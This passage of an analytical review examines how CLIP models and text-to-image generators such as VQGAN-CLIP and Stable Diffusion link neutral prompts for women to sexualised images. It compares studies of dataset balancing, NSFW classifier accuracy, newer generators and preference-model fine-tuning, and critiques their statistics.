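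Comparing existing CLIP models can partly substitute for retraining them. OpenCLIP offers models with the same architecture trained on either LAION-400M or the larger LAION-2B-en, and *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) used such pairs to study the effect of the dataset. In their review of earlier work, Girrbach and colleagues report that Al Sahili and colleagues found twice as much gender skew with the larger dataset. They also describe a study of racial bias in which switching to the larger dataset made some large models more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals and some small models less likely to do so. The effect of a dataset may therefore depend on the model trained on it, although the regression across 131 models found no general effect of architecture. These pairs also can't show which difference between the datasets causes a change in bias, because the datasets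 differ in size, selection and content.

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, ran a more controlled experiment at Google DeepMind. They trained more than 150 models on either the original or a balanced version of WebLI, a large private collection of web images with alt text. Their balancing algorithm removes about 10 per cent of the image-text pairs so that women and men appear equally often and no listed occupation appears with one gender more than the other. It checks both the image and the caption for gender and occupation, because either may contain an association that the other lacks.

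Balancing reduced the association between gender and occupation, but most of it remained. In the largest experiment, the researchers showed a model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked it to choose which person had a given job. They recorded the gap between the probabilities of choosing the man and the woman. The table shows this gap, in percentage points, for the most biased occupation.

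| Collection of photographs | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model favours one gender by about 69 to 31. After balancing, the split is still 65 to 35.

Part of the remaining bias may come from objects and settings. A model can link pilots with men because cockpits resemble other machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers therefore also tried to separate gender from objects such as computers and briefcases. In their smaller experiments, this left more occupational bias than simple balancing did, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once. The models in the table used the more complicated method, so simple balancing might have reduced their bias more.

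The timing of the change in training data also mattered. A model's general tendency to guess "man" or "woman" for unrelated pictures depended mainly on the last data it saw, even if that data made up only a tenth of its training. Its associations between gender and occupation changed gradually with the total time it spent on balanced data. Sexual associations probably behave more like the occupational ones, because they also link gender to a particular kind of content. If so, a short final round of training on cleaner data would remove only part of them.

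WebLI's makers had already filtered out inappropriate content, so this experiment could not test the effect of pornography. OpenAI came closer to testing it when it filtered sexual and violent images out of GLIDE's training data, but it did not test whether innocent words had sexual associations. A direct test would be to train two CLIP models on the same data, one with the pornographic image-text pairs removed and the other with an equal number of random pairs removed. Comparing how close "wife" and "husband" are to the same set of sexual images in each model would show how much of the association depends on the pornography.

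## Sexualised images from text-to-image generators

When an image generator turns a harmless description of a woman into a picture of a half-naked figure, it shows the kind of link that Caliskan and colleagues feared. Several groups have looked for such pictures. Their results are clearer for early generators than for recent ones, and few of the studies can show whether CLIP is responsible. This problem is different from "undressing" tools, which people use deliberately to make someone in a photograph appear naked and which the EU banned from 2 December 2026.

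### CLIP as a judge and as a text encoder

VQGAN-CLIP, an early open-source generator, uses CLIP to judge a picture while it takes shape. Its other half, VQGAN, is a program that turns a grid of numbers, z, into a picture. VQGAN-CLIP starts from random numbers, computes CLIP's vector for the resulting picture and compares it with CLIP's vector for the prompt. It then changes z slightly so that the two vectors become more similar, and repeats this many times. In short, it searches for the z that maximises

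cos(image encoder(VQGAN(z)), text encoder(prompt))

The VQGAN that Wolfe and colleagues tested was trained on ImageNet photographs and does not process text, so only CLIP connected prompts with pictures. If a harmless prompt produces a naked body, most of that association must come from CLIP, although VQGAN influences which shapes are easy to produce.

However, this kind of search exaggerates associations. Even if bare skin raises the similarity by only 0.01, the program will keep adding it, because the formula rewards the most similar picture, not the most typical one. The inverted images of Kazemi and colleagues have the same weakness.

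The only part of CLIP that Stable Diffusion 1 uses to make pictures is the text encoder. Its developers added random noise to captioned pictures from LAION-5B and trained a network to remove the noise, guided by each caption's CLIP vectors. They kept the encoder fixed during this training. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the vectors of the user's prompt.

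A sexual association can enter this system at two points, and the finished images look the same either way. The text encoder may represent a harmless prompt with vectors similar to those of pornographic captions, and the network will then tend to produce similar images for both. Or the network may have learned the association from its own training images, which could happen even with a perfect encoder.

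### The fourth experiment of Wolfe and colleagues

Wolfe and colleagues gave both generators neutral prompts for young people of each sex and counted the sexualised pictures. Two of the researchers also independently judged VQGAN-CLIP's pictures of 18-year-olds, 100 of women and 100 of men, and an open-source NSFW classifier labelled the same pictures.

| Judge | Pictures of women counted as sexualised | Pictures of men counted as sexualised |
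|---|---|---|
| First rater | 75% | 9% |
| Second rater | 88% | 12% |
| NSFW classifier | 47% | 3% |

Many of the pictures of women left out the head and showed only what appeared to be naked body parts. Wolfe and colleagues connect this with the definition of sexual objectification, because a prompt for a person produced a body part. The pictures were also distorted and often cartoonish.

The raters belonged to the research team and could usually tell whether a picture was meant to show a woman, so their expectations may have influenced their ratings of borderline cases. Such bias can hardly explain gaps of 66 and 76 percentage points, so there is strong evidence that this generator produced sexual pictures from a neutral prompt for a young woman.

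For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier counted 42 per cent of the pictures of 18-year-old women as sexualised and no more than 9 per cent of the pictures of men. The count appears to include pictures that the generator's safety checker had replaced with a black image. Leu and colleagues later found that the checker supplied with version 1.5 wrongly flags pictures of women more often than pictures of men, so some of the 42 per cent may be false alarms.

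Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from ViT-L/14, the CLIP model that showed only small effects for anger and sadness in the first experiment. Either those tests poorly predict a generator's output, or much of the sexualisation came from the generator's own training images.

Wolfe and colleagues also found that the generators produced sexualised images of girls under 18 far more often than of boys. They did not look at these images, for ethical reasons.

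### NSFW classifiers as measuring tools

Wolfe and colleagues compared the classifier with human raters to check whether it simply flags women more readily than men. They conclude that it flags images less readily than a person does, which is true of the totals. The comparison between women and men is less reassuring. The classifier caught at most 47 of the 75 pictures of women that the first rater judged sexualised (63 per cent), and at most 3 of the 9 pictures of men (33 per cent). With the second rater, the figures are 53 and 25 per cent.

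The classifier therefore made sexualisation look rarer, but more unequal between women and men, than the raters' counts did. Sexualised pictures of women were about 16 times as common as those of men by the classifier's count, and seven or eight times as common by the raters' counts. The figure of 16 is very imprecise because it rests on three pictures of men.

The raters and the classifier disagree partly because they use different definitions. The raters counted a picture as sexualised if its framing cut off the face, or if it showed someone lying on a bed with bare skin. The classifier's categories cover nudity, sexual acts and explicit artwork, so its makers may never have meant it to catch some of the pictures it "missed".

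Wolfe and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for the two raters and the classifier together. This statistic measures how consistently several judges rank the same items, with a maximum of 1. The judges did agree on individual pictures, but less closely than 0.86 suggests. Alpha hardly changes if one judge is consistently stricter than the others, so it can be high even when the judges' rates differ as much as 47 and 88 per cent. The calculation also combines pictures of women and men. The difference between the sexes alone would have produced an alpha of about 0.68, even if the judges had agreed no better than chance on which pictures within each sex were sexualised.

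For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) recruited students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India to look for harmful output from image generators. They then ran the images the students reported through ShieldGemma 2, a Google classifier. It passed as safe 85 per cent of the images that the students had marked as sexually explicit, compared with 49 per cent of those marked as violent or graphic. Some of the sexual images may have been mild by the standards of the classifier's developers but offensive by local ones. Even so, a researcher who relied on the classifier would have reported few of the sexual images that the students found.

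A classifier can miss sexual images and flag harmless ones, and which error is more common depends on the images. Distorted bodies from VQGAN-CLIP look quite unlike the photographs that developers usually train these classifiers on.

People can correct a classifier's count if they label a sample by hand:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a classifier flags 47 per cent of a set of pictures as sexualised, and that it detects 60 per cent of the sexualised pictures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. The true share is then (0.47 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or about 78 per cent. Researchers have to measure both error rates on pictures from the same generator, and separately for women and men, because the rates can differ between the sexes. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, tried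 automatic ratings of clothing and age, found them too unreliable and paid people to do the rating instead.

### The Lensa avatars

Late in 2022, the photo app Lensa became popular for a feature that turned a few selfies into a set of portraits. Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, ordered 100. According to Huxiu's Chinese article *AI，为什么总在画美女？* ("Why is AI always drawing beautiful women?", 2026), 16 of the portraits showed her topless and another 14 showed her in sexual poses and very little clothing. Her male colleagues appeared as astronauts, explorers and inventors.

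None of them had written a prompt, so they had not asked for sexual content. The generator may not have supplied all of it, though, because an app of this kind has to send the generator some instruction, and the app's makers could have chosen different styles for women and men. Heikkilä's count also concerns only one person, but it shows how the association can affect someone who uses such an app. A woman sent in ordinary pictures of her face, and nearly a third of the results were sexualised pictures of her.

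### Newer generators

In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Each prompt asked for a front-facing photograph of an Asian, Black or White woman or man, either with no further description or with a trait such as "happy" or "untrustworthy". With both models, women appeared with bare shoulders, necks and cleavage more often than men, whatever the trait. An NSFW classifier also flagged more of the pictures of women.

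The first observation comes from looking at the pictures, without a formal count. The second depends on the same classifier that Wolfe and colleagues used. Doh and colleagues concede that such classifiers may be biased against women, and they did not check this one against human raters. The two findings support each other, but neither shows how large the difference is. Bare shoulders are much milder than what VQGAN-CLIP produced.

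They also measured whether faces generated from a prompt that named no trait were closer to the generator's "attractive" or "unattractive" faces. In version 2.1, most were closer to the unattractive ones. In version 3.5, only women's faces were closer to the attractive ones. This result relies on CLIP's vectors, which may contain the bias under study. With vectors from a face-recognition program, the shift towards attractiveness in version 3.5 was again larger for women, but most groups of men also showed some shift.

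*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to show the opposite. Its prompts combined the words for a man, a woman and a non-binary person with flattering, unflattering or neutral descriptions of looks. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from F-Lite, which was trained only on pictures labelled safe for work. Sixty women and non-binary people who use social media rated 1,200 of the generated pictures, with three ratings for each, on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (nudity or sexualised).

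About 22 per cent of the answers fell in the upper half of the scale. Dinkar and colleagues describe this as 22 per cent of images containing explicit content, which is too strong, since a 4 out of 6 may mean only a suggestive pose. They also report that neutral prompts for women drew significantly lower ratings than unflattering prompts for women (by 0.47 points), unflattering prompts for men (by 0.49) and flattering prompts for men (by 0.62).

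That result may be reversed. The differences come from statsmodels, a statistics package that lists two groups and subtracts the first average from the second, so a positive difference means the second group averaged higher. The published table lists flattering prompts for men first and neutral prompts for women second, with a difference of +0.62. If the table is the package's unaltered output, neutral prompts for women drew higher ratings than flattering prompts for men.

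Reversing the signs would also remove the study's odd result that raters supposedly found women with flattering descriptions more "exaggeratedly ugly" than women with neutral ones. The averages for the nine groups would show whether the signs are reversed. Until someone publishes them, the study is poor evidence on whether newer generators sexualise women more or less.

Castleman and Korolova compared Black and White girls and young women, instead of women and men, to look for adultification, the tendency to see Black girls as older and more sexually mature than White girls of the same age. For each of four generators, the researchers made 360 pictures of a girl or young woman in a dress, and 192 American raters estimated her age and scored how revealing her outfit was from 1 to 5. The table gives the average for Black women minus the average for White women when the prompt specified an age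 of 18. An asterisk marks p below 0.01.

| Generator | Difference in estimated age (years) | Difference in how revealing the outfit was |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's generator | +2.2* | +0.21 |
| Playground v2.5 | +3.5* | +0.77* |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | +2.5* | +0.12 |
| FLUX.1 | −0.5 | +0.07 |

At this age, only Playground shows both parts of the pattern clearly. Castleman and Korolova also count Meta's generator as biased, based on results for all the ages they tested. In their abstract, they attribute the bias to image generators in general, but the results for two of the four generators do not support this.

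At age 18, Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed women of both groups in more revealing clothes than the other two generators did, so an equal score for both groups does not mean that a generator avoids sexualised images. Every prompt contained one of three words about attractiveness, one of which was openly sexual. The study therefore shows that some generators respond differently to the same loaded description depending on a woman's ethnicity. It cannot show how often they sexualise women when the prompt contains no such word.

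The students who worked with Rastogi and colleagues reported sexual content in response to harmless prompts. One prompt described two people in the rain, and a student flagged the resulting image for sexual intimacy. Rastogi and colleagues call this over-sexualisation and write that it happened frequently, but they do not present it as specific to women. The frequency is hard to judge because the students were looking for failures and submitted only those, so the 26,139 submissions do not show how many harmless prompts produced harmless images. The seven generators included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen 2, which were old by 2026.

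Together, the newer studies make it plausible that the default is milder, with women more often appearing young, pretty and lightly dressed. None of them repeats Wolfe and colleagues' simple comparison using neutral prompts for adults of both sexes and human raters for all the pictures.

### Training images

The most obvious source of such a default is the generator's own training pictures. Doh and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that 20 per cent of the captions with "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data contained explicit terms, a figure of the same order as the counts in the 2021 audit of LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues found that LAION-400M predicts whether Stable Diffusion generates women or men for an occupation. This makes training data a plausible explanation for sexual content too, although they did not test this.

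Cleaner data does not seem to have solved the problem. Stability AI has not disclosed the training images for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the model's developers say they used NSFW classifiers, scores for visual appeal and captions written by an AI model. Doh and colleagues still found more bare skin on women than on men in generated images. Dinkar and colleagues found no significant difference between F-Lite and Stable Diffusion 3.5 across their eight questions, one of which was about sexual content.

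Filtering out pornography probably would not change how women dress in the remaining pictures, because a photograph of a woman in a low-cut dress passes the filter. If most photographs of women on the web resemble advertising, the generator will learn to draw women that way by default. Selecting training pictures for visual appeal could strengthen this tendency. Nobody has tested either explanation directly by training the same generator with and without the filtering and selection and comparing how it draws women.

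### The text encoder

VQGAN-CLIP is the best evidence that CLIP's associations can be enough to produce sexualised images, since the rest of that system never learned from captions. This evidence does not apply directly to Stable Diffusion, which learns what to draw for a prompt from its own training images.

The encoder still matters there because it determines which prompts the network can tell apart. Suppose pornographic and family pictures both have captions with the word "wife". If the encoder gives the two kinds of caption clearly different vectors, the network can learn a separate style for each. If the vectors are nearly the same, the network has to learn one mixture for both, and some innocent prompts will produce pornographic images.

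Developers can replace CLIP as the text encoder with a language model, or combine the two. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses two CLIP text encoders and T5, a language model trained only on text. Such a model cannot have learned that a word accompanies pornographic photographs, but it may have learned from web text that the word appears near sexual vocabulary, as GloVe did. The network that generates the image also learns from captioned images, whichever encoder it uses, so dropping CLIP would remove only one of three possible sources of sexualised associations.

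A fair test of the text encoder's effect would be to train the same image network twice on the same pictures, once with CLIP as the text encoder and once with a language model. Comparing existing generators can't isolate that effect, because they also differ in their training data and in what their developers did after the main training.

### Fine-tuning and preference models

Developers and users often fine-tune a generator by training it further on a smaller set of pictures or towards a particular goal. Much of this work serves people who want sexual images. Huxiu cites a 2025 study of Civitai, a website where people share generated pictures, in which the share of NSFW (not safe for work) pictures rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024. Those pictures mostly reflect what users asked for. Other people's results could change if developers train new models on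 these pictures, or if someone builds an app on a generator that another user has fine-tuned for sexual images.

Developers also fine-tune generators to make pictures that people like. For this they use a preference model, which gives every combination of prompt and picture a score, s. They train it on choices between two pictures, A and B, with a formula such as

P(a person prefers A) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))]

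A picture that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the generator to produce higher-scoring pictures.

PickScore is a widely used model of this type. Its data come from a web app on which users typed a prompt, saw two pictures and chose the one they preferred. According to Huxiu, the operators removed users who made NSFW pictures, but many sexual prompts remained. Huxiu also reports that a 2024 paper on preference models, which it does not name, found that fine-tuning with PickScore led to more NSFW pictures even for prompts unrelated to sex. Huxiu gives no figures, so the size of the effect and any difference between pictures of women and men remain unclear.

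A user who asks for a sexual picture and is offered two will usually choose the more sexual one. If the preference model learns from such choices to score bare skin higher in general, it will also do so when the prompt asks for a doctor or a tourist. In a hypothetical example, 5 per cent of a generator's pictures of women are revealing, and fine-tuning makes a revealing picture three times as likely relative to any other. The share then rises to 15 out of 110, or about 14 per cent, even though users' prompts have not changed.

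PickScore is a CLIP model fine-tuned on these choices. A developer who removes CLIP from the text encoder but then fine-tunes the generator with PickScore is again using CLIP to score images, as VQGAN-CLIP did. Any sexual association that remains in PickScore could then influence the generator again, along with the tastes of the app's users.
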